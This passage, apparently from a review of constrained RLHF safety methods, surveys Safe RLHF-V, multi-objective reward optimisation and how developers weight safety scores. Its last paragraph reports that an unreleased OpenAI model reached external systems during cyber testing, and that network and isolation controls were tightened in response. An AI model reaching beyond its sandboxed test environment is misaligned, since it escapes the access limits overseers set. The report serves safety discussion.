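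Other extensions concern what the scores measure. *Safe RLHF-V* applies the approach to models that handle images as well as text. Existing datasets for these models had not separated safety from general preference. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, maximises one quality of the answers while keeping others above chosen thresholds, so a designer can constrain qualities besides harm.

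Descriptions of large developers' methods are less exact. Dai and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed using safety-related attack prompts in RLHF, but this concerns the training data, not the objective. They describe Meta's Llama 2 as relying on hand-set weights to balance its scores. Chittepu and colleagues describe the Llama 2 work in one place as a heuristic combination of two reward models and in another as using the safety model as a constraint. These accounts don't establish whether any developer trains its leading models of 2026 under an explicit cost limit with a multiplier.

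eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. This is a case of the safe exploration problem, because the risk arose before the model's release. OpenAI responded by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run and tightening network access, permissions and the isolation of its test systems. Such controls restrict what a model can reach whatever its training objective, and do not depend on a learned estimate of harm.
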